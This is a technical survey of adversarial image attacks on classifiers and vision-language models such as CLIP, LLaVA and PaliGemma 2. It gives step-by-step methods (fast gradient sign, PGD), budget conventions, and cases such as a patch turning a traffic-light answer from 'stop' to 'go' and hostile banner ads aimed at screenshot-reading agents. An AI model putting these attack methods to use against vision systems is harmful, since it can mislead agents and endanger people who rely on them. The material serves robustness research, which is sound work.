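# Adversarial Examples Against Vision-Language Models and the Difficulty of Robust Image Classification

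## How image models classify and how an adversarial image is made

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within a stated limit, to make a machine-learning model give the wrong output. For images, the limit is usually so tight that a person comparing the original and altered versions sees no difference. In the best-known case, an altered photograph of a panda still looks like a panda, but an image classifier labels it a gibbon. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the altered input looks natural, lies very close to a real example, and causes the model to give the wrong output.

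Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them. Adversarial images are a form of evasion, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and changes only the input to the finished model. Evasion is older than modern image recognition. In 2004, researchers showed that spammers could defeat simple spam filters by adding innocent words to their messages. A similar weakness was later found in image classifiers and in the newer models that connect images with text.

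### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels reaches a classifier as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and most software rescales them to between 0 and 1. A neural network passes the numbers through many layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer gives one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The class with the highest probability is the model's answer.

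Training sets the model's weights by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each measuring how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The backpropagation algorithm computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network, and training moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

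An attacker uses the same method but changes the pixels instead of the weights. The backward pass continues to the input, where it gives one slope for every pixel value. If the slope is +2, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.02; if the slope is −2, lowering it by 0.01 does the same. The attacker therefore knows whether to raise or lower each of the 150,528 values, without knowing which features the network uses to classify the image. Each change raises the loss very little, but the many small increases add up.

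### CLIP: classifying by comparison with text

An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of classes built into its last layer, but CLIP, a model from OpenAI, does not. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts collected from the internet. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and both embeddings have the same length so they can be compared.

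CLIP compares an image embedding with a text embedding by cosine similarity, which scales both to length one, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Training used batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. For each batch, the training procedure computed the similarity of every image with every text, then adjusted both encoders to raise the values for the true pairs and lower them for the mismatched pairs. Radford and colleagues first tried training the model to predict the exact words of each caption, but dropped that approach because the model learned far more slowly.

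Zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into classes the model was never explicitly trained to predict, then needs only a list of class names. For the classes dog, cat and car, the user writes three sentences of the form "A photo of a dog.", and the text encoder embeds each one once. Suppose the embedding of a dog photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the dog sentence, 0.25 with the cat sentence and 0.19 with the car sentence. CLIP multiplies these similarities by a learned factor before the softmax, which widens the gaps between them. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) gives the usual setting as a temperature of 0.01, which means multiplying by 100. The scores become 28, 25 and 19, and the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 0.01%.

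The multiplication lets an attacker change the answer by shifting the similarities only slightly. A perturbation is the array of pixel changes added to an image. If it lowers the dog similarity by 0.02 and raises the cat similarity by 0.02, the answer becomes cat, with a probability of about 73%. The attacker does not need to change the text. The three text embeddings act as the weights of an ordinary last layer, as Radford and colleagues point out, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss runs back through the similarities and the image encoder to the pixels.

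The method works well on clean images. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, matching the original ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. The wording of the sentences affects accuracy. A bare class name such as "crane" could mean a bird or a machine, and putting names into the sentence "A photo of a …" added 1.3 percentage points. Averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5. Radford and colleagues also called zero-shot CLIP much more robust than ordinary ImageNet models of equal accuracy, but they were referring to images drawn from a different source than the training set, not images that an opponent has altered.

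### How an image reaches a language model

Unlike CLIP, which can rank sentences but not write them, generative vision-language models can produce text. Many are built by attaching an image encoder like CLIP's to a language model. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), is a clear example. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how it processes an image and a question. The software crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches. CLIP's image encoder produces one embedding per patch, and a small adapter converts each embedding into a visual token, a list of numbers like those the language model uses for words. The visual tokens come before the embedded words of the user's question, and the language model generates its answer from this combined sequence, one piece of text at a time.

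The adapter is small. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* it is a single matrix, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes it as a small multi-layer network. The first training stage uses captioned pictures and trains only the adapter. Later stages change some of the language model's weights, but CLIP's image encoder stays frozen throughout. An attacker can exploit this design because every step from pixel to answer is differentiable, so a gradient can be computed from the words of the answer back to the image. The attacker can also get the image encoder's weights, which OpenAI has published.

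### The discovery

By 2013 deep networks had become the best image classifiers available, and most people in the field assumed that an image very close to a correctly classified one should get the same label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested that assumption by searching for counterexamples. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r such that the network classified x + r as l and every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it by using the standard optimiser L-BFGS to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l. They tried different weights until they found the smallest r that still produced label l.

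The method worked on every network and every image they tried. They made barely visible changes to pictures chosen at random, and AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labelled all the changed pictures "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. They named such images adversarial examples.

Adversarial changes cause errors because of their direction rather than their size. In a comparison on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the same kind of network still classified 51% of them correctly.

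Surprisingly, the examples also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Examples made for one network fooled a differently shaped network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, and a network trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2 to 3% for random noise of equal size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a size of 0.1, the rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused errors less than 3% of the time. So the weakness did not come only from accidents of one training run, although the effect was much weaker across separate training data.

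*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented at a conference in 2013, also used gradients to evade support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and neural networks. But researchers usually trace this line of work on deep image classifiers to Szegedy and colleagues.

### The attacker's problem and its one-step solution

Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong answer and looked for the smallest change that produced it. Most later work turns this round, fixing the size of the change and looking for the greatest harm. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker wants

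$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, L the loss and δ the perturbation. The number ε is the perturbation budget. The norm written here, L-infinity, is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the condition means that no value may move by more than ε. Other norms are possible, and the choice has consequences of its own. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network in reasonable time, because the loss has many separate peaks. An attack is a method of finding a good point, and an attack that fails has not proved that there is nothing to find.

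The cheapest method takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or −1. If the loss were a linear function of the image, its change would be the sum, over all pixel values, of slope times change. The budget limits each value separately, so changing one by the full amount doesn't reduce how much the others can change. The best choice is therefore to move every value by exactly ε in the direction given by the sign of its slope, whatever the slope's size, and the loss then grows by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that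 they are close enough to linear over short distances for the step to work. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that in practice one also clips the result to the valid pixel range.

With ε = 0.007, a change about as large as the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, one step of the method changed the label GoogLeNet gave to the well-known photograph of a panda. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of ε = 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. The method needed one backward pass per image, whereas the earlier search needed a whole optimisation, so it became practical to make adversarial examples by the thousand.

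### Many small steps: PGD

A single long step trusts slopes measured at the starting point. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes short steps and measures again after each one. Mądry and colleagues did not invent it, but they made it the standard attack. Its update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The formula printed in their paper has the gradient at x, but the method takes it at the current point, xᵗ. Π is the projection that returns the image to the nearest allowed point. Under an L-infinity limit, this means moving any pixel value that differs from its original by more than ε back to that limit, then trimming values to the valid range. The attacker usually starts from a random point, made by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel value.

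For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale and seven steps of size 2. For MNIST, they used a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale and 40 steps of size 0.01. Both sets of steps add up to more than the budget, so a pixel can move from its original value to the limit even if an early step goes in the wrong direction.

A toy case shows the parts at work. Take an image of three pixels with brightness a, b and c, and a classifier with two classes, whose margin (the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one) is

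$$m = 4a - 4.8b - 6c + 10ab + 4.5$$

A positive margin m means the model's answer is correct. The probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The clean image is (0.50, 0.40, 0.95), which gives a margin of 0.88. In this example, the budget is 0.10, the step size is 0.06, and the random start is (0.51, 0.42, 0.90).

The slopes of the margin are 4 + 10b for the first pixel, 10a − 4.8 for the second and −6 for the third. At the random start they equal 8.2, 0.3 and −6. The loss rises when the margin falls, so the attacker lowers the first two pixels and raises the third. The first step gives (0.45, 0.36, 0.96). Each value is within 0.10 of the clean image, so the projection changes nothing.

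At the new point the slopes are 7.6, −0.3 and −6. The second has changed sign because it depends on the first pixel, which is now darker. The attacker therefore lowers the first pixel and raises the other two, arriving at (0.39, 0.42, 1.02). The projection then raises the first pixel to 0.40, the lowest value allowed, and lowers the third to 1, the brightest possible value. The resulting point, (0.40, 0.42, 1.00), has a negative margin.

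| Point | Pixels (a, b, c) | Margin | Probability of correct class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.50, 0.40, 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Random start | 0.51, 0.42, 0.90 | 1.27 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| PGD, step 1 | 0.45, 0.36, 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| PGD, step 2 | 0.40, 0.42, 1.00 | −0.24 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Fast gradient sign, from clean image | 0.40, 0.30, 1.00 | −0.14 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

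The random start happened to leave the attacker worse off, but two PGD steps more than made up for it. The fast gradient sign method also fools this classifier, but it reaches a lower loss than PGD because it moves the second pixel the full distance in a direction that increased the loss only at first. A third PGD step would raise that pixel's value again.

To test how good the points found by PGD are, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in different places, often far apart, but with nearly the same loss. From these results on two small datasets, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist. The number of steps also matters. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained to resist attack, classified 87.3% of clean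 images correctly, 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

Networks without such training, including CLIP, are far less robust. Su and Balogh attacked CLIP with ten PGD steps of 1/255 within a budget of 4/255, maximising the zero-shot loss described above. CLIP's average accuracy across 13 datasets fell from 62.57% to 0.11%. On a set of pet photographs, its accuracy fell from 87.44% to zero.

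### What the attacker knows and wants

All these attacks use the gradient, so they require access to the model's weights, which is called the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker does not have the weights. The attacker can instead send the model many images and learn from its answers, or compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model that the attacker can inspect. The second method relies on transfer, the finding by Szegedy and colleagues that a perturbation made for one network can also fool another. A surrogate also helps when the target has no gradient, and *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, suggests using one to attack decision trees. Older usage calls both methods black-box, but *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) calls query attacks grey-box and reserves "black-box" for transfer attacks.

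An attack is much more effective when the attacker knows the model's weights. Seven PGD steps computed on the weights of Mądry and colleagues' resistant CIFAR-10 network reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack reduced it only to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy, and to 86.0%, hardly below its clean accuracy, when computed on a copy with ordinary training. A defender who tested only with the ordinarily trained copy would think the problem nearly solved, so most researchers test defences white-box, even though few real attackers have the weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the secret is out.

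An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a label the attacker has chosen. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes these goals as C(x_adv) ≠ y and C(x_adv) = y*, where C is the classifier's answer, y the correct label and y* the chosen label. The methods differ only slightly. An untargeted attack increases the loss for the correct label and a targeted attack decreases the loss for the chosen one, so the plus sign in the fast gradient sign method becomes a minus, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out. But a targeted attack can be much harder. In the example with three classes, an untargeted attacker only has to close the gap of 0.03 between dog and cat, while an attacker who wants "car" has to close a gap of 0.09 and also keep the cat similarity down.

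## What the perturbation budget epsilon limits and what it misses

The fast gradient sign method and PGD, as described above, work under an L-infinity budget. Other norms measure the same perturbation differently and leave the attacker a different kind of freedom. If δᵢ is the change to the i-th pixel value, the three common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of changed pixels}$$

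An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every value in the image, but each only a little, so the change usually looks like faint noise or is invisible. An L2 budget limits the overall size of the change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few values or spread across many. If the budget is 0.5 and values range from 0 to 1, the attacker may change one value by 0.5, four values by 0.25 each, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.009 each. An L0 budget limits only how many pixels change, so the attacker may turn each chosen pixel from black to white. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) also lists the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, but most work on robustness uses L-infinity or L2.

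### The usual budgets and how to convert them

Papers usually write an L-infinity budget as a fraction of 255, the highest brightness value in an image file. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight steps, or about 0.031 on a 0–1 scale. Some papers drop the denominator and write ε = 8.

A few budgets have become conventions. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) set up a public ranking of defences with one fixed budget for each dataset and norm. Work on CLIP mostly uses smaller budgets. For example, in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train and test defences at 1/255 to 4/255. Several universal attacks, which add one perturbation to many images, allow 12/255, so their success rates cannot be compared directly with the accuracy of these defences.

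| Setting | Norm | Budget | Change per value if spread evenly (steps out of 255) | L2 length if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | L-infinity | 8/255 | 8 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | L2 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet (224 by 224) | L-infinity | 4/255 | 4 | 6.1 |
| Most CLIP defences (224 by 224) | L-infinity | 1/255 to 4/255 | 1 to 4 | 1.5 to 6.1 |
| Several universal attacks (224 by 224) | L-infinity | 12/255 | 12 | 18.3 |

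The L2 lengths in the last column are upper limits, reached when an attack changes every one of n pixel values by exactly ε. The squared changes then add up to nε², so the L2 length is ε√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, whose square root is about 55.4, and 55.4 × 8/255 is about 1.74. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388, and 388 × 4/255 is about 6.1. An attack that changes some values by less than ε, or clips them at pure black or white, produces a shorter perturbation.

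On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity budget allows a total L2 change of up to 1.74, about three and a half times the L2 budget of 0.5. The smaller budget still allows some changes that the larger one forbids. An L2 attacker limited to 0.5 can darken a single value by 127 steps, which breaks the L-infinity rule. A defence that withstands every perturbation under one rule may therefore fail under the other.

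The L2 length that an L-infinity budget permits grows with image size. A budget of 8/255 permits a length of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 on a 224 by 224 image, although each value can move by the same eight steps. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, by Dong, Fu and colleagues, divides the L2 length by √n to compare budgets across image sizes. Its ImageNet budget on this scale is the square root of 0.001, an average change of about eight steps per value. For L-infinity attacks on ImageNet, it uses 16/255, four times the later *RobustBench* figure. Researchers also choose budgets to suit the dataset. Mądry and colleagues allowed 0.3 on MNIST, about 76 steps, because a handwritten digit stays readable under changes that would ruin a photograph.

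### Accuracy as the budget grows

Robust accuracy measured at one budget is a single point on a curve of accuracy against ε. Each attack has a smallest ε at which it succeeds on a given image. Dong, Fu and colleagues find this value by binary search, lowering the budget after a success and raising it after a failure. The accuracy at any ε is the share of images whose smallest successful budget is larger than ε. The curve starts at the clean accuracy, because images the model already gets wrong need no perturbation, and it cannot rise as ε increases.

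One ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 92.6% of clean images correctly but none at 8/255 under the basic iterative method, which is close to PGD. The median successful perturbation was 0.002, about half of one brightness step and too small for an ordinary image file to store exactly. Two networks trained on adversarial examples generated during training were much more robust. At 8/255, the one that used the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 48.3% accuracy, and the one that used a variant called TRADES kept 56.8%. With a large enough budget, though, iterative attacks reduced the accuracy of all eight models in the comparison to zero.

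TRADES was ahead at ε = 0.05 but behind at ε = 0.15. Accuracy curves can cross like this when one defence protects more images against small perturbations and another protects fewer images against larger ones. Suppose defence A keeps 70 of 100 images correct up to 5/255 and loses them all beyond it, while defence B keeps only 50 correct but does so up to 10/255. At 4/255, A has 70 images correct and B has 50. At 8/255, A has none and B still has 50. Someone who knew only one of these results would choose the wrong defence for the other budget.

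The same thing happens with CLIP. Dong, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with earlier ways of fine-tuning CLIP on adversarial images, including TeCoA, PMG-FT and FARE. They trained the models with a budget of 1/255, then attacked them with 20-step PGD at increasing budgets. The figures are average percentage accuracies over 15 datasets.

| Fine-tuning method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
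|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.62 | 38.91 | 25.43 | 14.72 | 8.38 |
| PMG-FT | 57.36 | 39.72 | 23.38 | 12.70 | 6.58 |
| FARE | 59.67 | 37.93 | 24.87 | 13.37 | 7.74 |
| Dong, Zhang and colleagues | 62.14 | 44.34 | 27.19 | 16.05 | 9.92 |

Among the three earlier methods, FARE leads on clean images, PMG-FT leads at 1/255 and TeCoA leads from 2/255 onwards. The gaps are often only a point or two, so a ranking at one budget would be weak evidence that any of the three is better. Accuracy varies much more between budgets than between methods. Every method loses at least three quarters of its 1/255 accuracy by 4/255.

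The training budget also affects the curve. When Dong, Zhang and colleagues trained their method at 4/255 instead, its accuracy at 4/255 rose from 9.92% to 19.04%, while its clean accuracy fell from 62.14% to 38.75%. Readers therefore need to know both the training budget and the test budget to judge how robust a defended model is.

### What people see inside the budget

All these accuracies count an answer as wrong if it differs from the original image's label. This is fair only if the perturbation doesn't change what the picture shows. Croce and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. They take their thresholds from the literature, where researchers chose them so that the true label should stay the same. Several experiments have tested what people see in perturbed images.

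Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations made for networks could also mislead people who saw an image only briefly. They computed each perturbation on ten networks together, after adding a layer to each that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. The budget was 32/255, large enough for people to notice. In each trial, a participant saw an image for about 63 milliseconds, then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. For comparison, the researchers also added the same perturbation upside down. The flipped version has the same size in every norm, but it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

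People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was flipped. In the cat and dog group, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one, and 29 of 35 were less accurate with it than with clean images. Two perturbations of equal size can therefore have different effects on human vision. Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures of neither class, such as an aeroplane, perturbed towards one of the two at an epsilon of 40/255, and participants picked the intended class more often than chance. However, they judged that viewers without a time limit would generally still name the original class.

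Many of the same researchers later tried the smaller budgets usual in machine learning, with no time limit. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed participants two versions of one picture side by side, at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. In one experiment with 389 people, one version of a picture of an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and the participant had to say which looked more like a cat. At 2/255, people chose the version the attacker intended on 52% of trials, where guessing gives 50%. A neural network not used to make the images chose it on 85.3%.

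The human effect is tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with the budget. It appeared only because the question forced a choice between two nearly identical pictures. When participants only had to name what a single image showed, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255. The brief-exposure result at 32/255 needs more caution. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit, and errors were still somewhat higher with the adversarial perturbation (13.5%) than with the flipped control (8.9%). They acknowledge that some of the original effect may have come from the perturbation covering useful parts of the picture.

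*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) doubts that people and networks respond to adversarial images in similar ways. Its participants agreed only weakly with networks, and agreement varied greatly between participants and images. Agreement fell to near chance when the experiments controlled for details such as the choice of images and answer options. The paper attributes much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. This finding is largely consistent with a rate of 52%, which is also close to chance. Both results fit the view that perturbations within the usual budgets rarely change what a picture shows, even if "imperceptible" is too strong a word for them. That assumption is less secure on CIFAR-10, where by one estimate people also misclassify about a tenth of attack images.

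The assumption fails at larger budgets, in a way that no norm would predict. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used 224 by 224 images and L2 budgets up to 30 for their main tests. The L2 distance between two ImageNet pictures is typically about 130, and random noise with an L2 norm of 30 does not stop people from recognising the object. The researchers ran PGD on several versions of the same network, one with ordinary training and the others with adversarial training. They then showed people each resulting image for 200 milliseconds and had them sort it into one of nine animal categories.

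Perturbations from the ordinary network barely affected people, but perturbations of the same length from a network trained to resist attack changed the animal they saw. At a budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbation targeted a particular category, people reported it about 60% of the time, against a chance rate of about 11%. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect did not depend on an unusually short glimpse.

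Gaziv and colleagues' result also raises a problem for scoring. If an attack with an L2 budget of 30 changes an image of a dog so that nearly everyone sees a cat, the usual definition of robust accuracy counts a model that answers "cat" as wrong, even though it agrees with the human viewers.

An L2 length of 30 is about five times the 6.1 that the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows. In the targeted experiments, perturbations from the most efficient network needed a length of about 9 before their effect on people passed the researchers' threshold of 10%, so the ImageNet budget is below the range where strong effects appear. Several universal attacks use a budget of 12/255, which allows lengths of up to 18.3 and therefore extends into that range. These attacks do not necessarily change what people see, since perturbations computed on ordinary networks had almost no effect on people even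 at a length of 30. But a budget of that size does not by itself guarantee that the label is preserved.

### Changes that the budget does not cover

A norm budget can also exclude changes that people hardly notice. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift, which looks almost the same to a person but can be very large in any of the usual norms. In an extreme case, a 224 by 224 image consists of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting it sideways by one pixel flips every value from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The L-infinity distance is 1 and the L2 distance is 388, the largest possible between two images of this size, although a viewer would call them the same picture. The distances are this large because the norms compare each pixel only with the pixel in the same position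 and do not measure whether a pattern has moved.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found that leading classifiers were vulnerable to rotations and translations. They found that adding rotated and shifted images to the training data helped relatively little. It helped significantly more to both train against worst-case transformations and combine the model's answers over several transformed inputs. Researchers have also studied other such changes, including shifts in colour.

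Patches exceed the budget in another way. The attacker alters only one region of the picture but may change it completely. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5% of a 224 by 224 image. If it moves each of its 7,500 values by 0.5 on average, its L2 length is at least 43, and a single value may change by the full range. Such a patch lies far outside every budget in the table and anyone can see it, but an attacker can print it and put it in front of a camera. In one well-known case, which Elsayed and colleagues reproduce, researchers optimised a patch over many viewpoints so that classifiers would report a toaster. The resulting patch has features that look rather like a toaster to people.

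NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* notes that attackers rarely control every pixel of an image. They may be able to alter only an object in a camera's view, or a banner advertisement on a page that an AI agent reads through screenshots. NVIDIA's engineers showed the vision-language model PaliGemma 2 a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. A perturbation spread over the whole picture changed the answer from "stop" to "go" within 20 optimisation steps. They then placed a white square in the picture and optimised only the pixels inside it. They warn that a patch made this way is brittle, because it must be placed exactly to the pixel and shadows, lighting or camera noise can spoil it. Randomly moving, rotating and brightening the picture during optimisation can make the patch more robust, but it also makes the optimisation harder.

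These cases support a criticism of the whole research programme. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that work motivated by security should offer at least one convincing example of a real attacker bound by the attack rules it studies. Such an example is hard to find for small norm budgets. An attacker who can edit every pixel of a file usually has no reason to limit each change to eight brightness steps unless a person will inspect the picture. Even then, a rotation, a crop or a plausible sticker might pass inspection.

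### Replacing the norm with a perceptual distance

If the problem is that norms measure similarity badly, a better measure might fix it. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues collected human ratings of adversarial images and used them to test fifteen measures of image fidelity as possible substitutes for the norms (*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, 2019). They report that L0, L2 and L-infinity do not correlate with human judgement.

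The best-known substitute is LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. It passes both images through a neural network and compares their activations instead of their pixels. At each position, it scales the activations to length one and then weights the differences, using weights learned from people's judgements of which images look alike. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS to define the budget, so the attacker may use any image at a distance of at most ε from the original. One budget can then cover different kinds of changes, provided their LPIPS distances are small.

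The drawback is that LPIPS relies on a neural network, which attackers can fool. *E-LPIPS* (2019) demonstrates this with a simple search that starts by measuring the LPIPS distance between a source picture and a slightly noisy copy. The search then looks for an image as close as possible to a quite different target picture, without exceeding that distance from the source. It ends far from the source, at images that people find dissimilar to it but whose LPIPS distance from it is no greater than the noisy copy's. A revised measure that applies random transformations to the images before comparing them is much harder to fool in this way.

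*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that perceptual similarity measures are also vulnerable to attack. People and all the tested measures agreed on which of two candidate pictures was closer to a reference. After an imperceptible perturbation, people still chose the same candidate, but the measures often ranked the other one closer. A budget based on such a measure can therefore admit pictures that look different and exclude pictures that look the same, which is the problem perceptual budgets were meant to fix. Asking people directly avoids this problem. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* does so during the search and reports that only a few rounds are needed, but nobody could consult a person at every step of training a large classifier.

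### The case for keeping a fixed budget

Defenders of norm budgets accept much of this. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded perturbations "necessary but not sufficient". They start with L-infinity and L2 budgets because those are the most studied, and they note that this robustness has uses outside security, such as transfer learning (reusing a trained network for a new task) and making models easier to interpret. A fixed budget also makes defences easier to compare. Croce and colleagues set up their ranking because more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples had appeared and it was often unclear which defences worked. By using the same dataset, norm, budget and attacks throughout, they could put more than 120 evaluations on one scale, which would have been impossible if every paper had used a different, more realistic threat model.

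Norm budgets also suit the available attacks, since PGD usually finds damaging perturbations within them. However, Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient methods do not reliably find the worst rotation or translation. A test that uses more natural changes could therefore make a weak defence look strong because the attack missed the harmful case.

Small-norm robustness is necessary as long as perturbations within the budget preserve the correct label. If changing each pixel value by up to four steps out of 255 leaves a picture of a dog looking like a dog, a model that changes its answer has made a mistake, even if a real attacker would prefer rotations or patches. The human experiments support the assumption that labels are preserved far better for 4/255 on ImageNet than for an L2 norm of 30.

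There is also some evidence that robustness under one norm carries over to another. Dong, Fu and colleagues found that networks trained against L-infinity attacks also resisted L2 attacks better than the alternatives did. But both norms describe small changes spread over the pixel grid, so this result is weak evidence of robustness to patches or rotations.

The dispute is sharpest when a paper moves from comparing defences to claiming security. Robust accuracy at 4/255 can show that one training method beats another at that budget, but it does not measure how often a hostile banner advertisement will succeed against a screenshot-reading agent. That attacker can change the banner's pixels without limit but cannot touch the rest of the page, so a useful test for the agent's operator would put the attack under the same conditions.

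## Why small perturbations change a classifier's answer

A perturbation of 4/255 doesn't visibly change a photograph, but it can reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to nearly zero. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Earlier explanations had blamed nearly the opposite, the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data. A little arithmetic is enough to check the argument from linearity.

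### Many small changes that add up

A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the products, so its score is w·x. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. The weights are the slopes here, so the fast gradient sign method finds the worst perturbation within an L-infinity budget exactly. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, that perturbation moves the score by

$$\varepsilon \cdot m \cdot n$$

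The budget ε stays the same however many pixels there are, but the shift grows in proportion to their number.

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528. Suppose every weight has a magnitude of 0.001 and ε is 4/255, or about 0.0157. The worst perturbation then moves the score by about 2.36. If positive scores mean "dog" and the clean image scores 1, the logistic function gives "dog" a probability of 73%. The attack lowers the score to −1.36 and the probability to 20%.

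Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each value rises or falls by ε, most of the products cancel, and the score typically shifts by only about ε·m·√n, or 0.006. Both perturbations have the same length in every norm, but the attacker's perturbation moves the score √n (388) times as far. The same arithmetic explains the early MNIST result in which heavy noise did less harm than a faint adversarial change.

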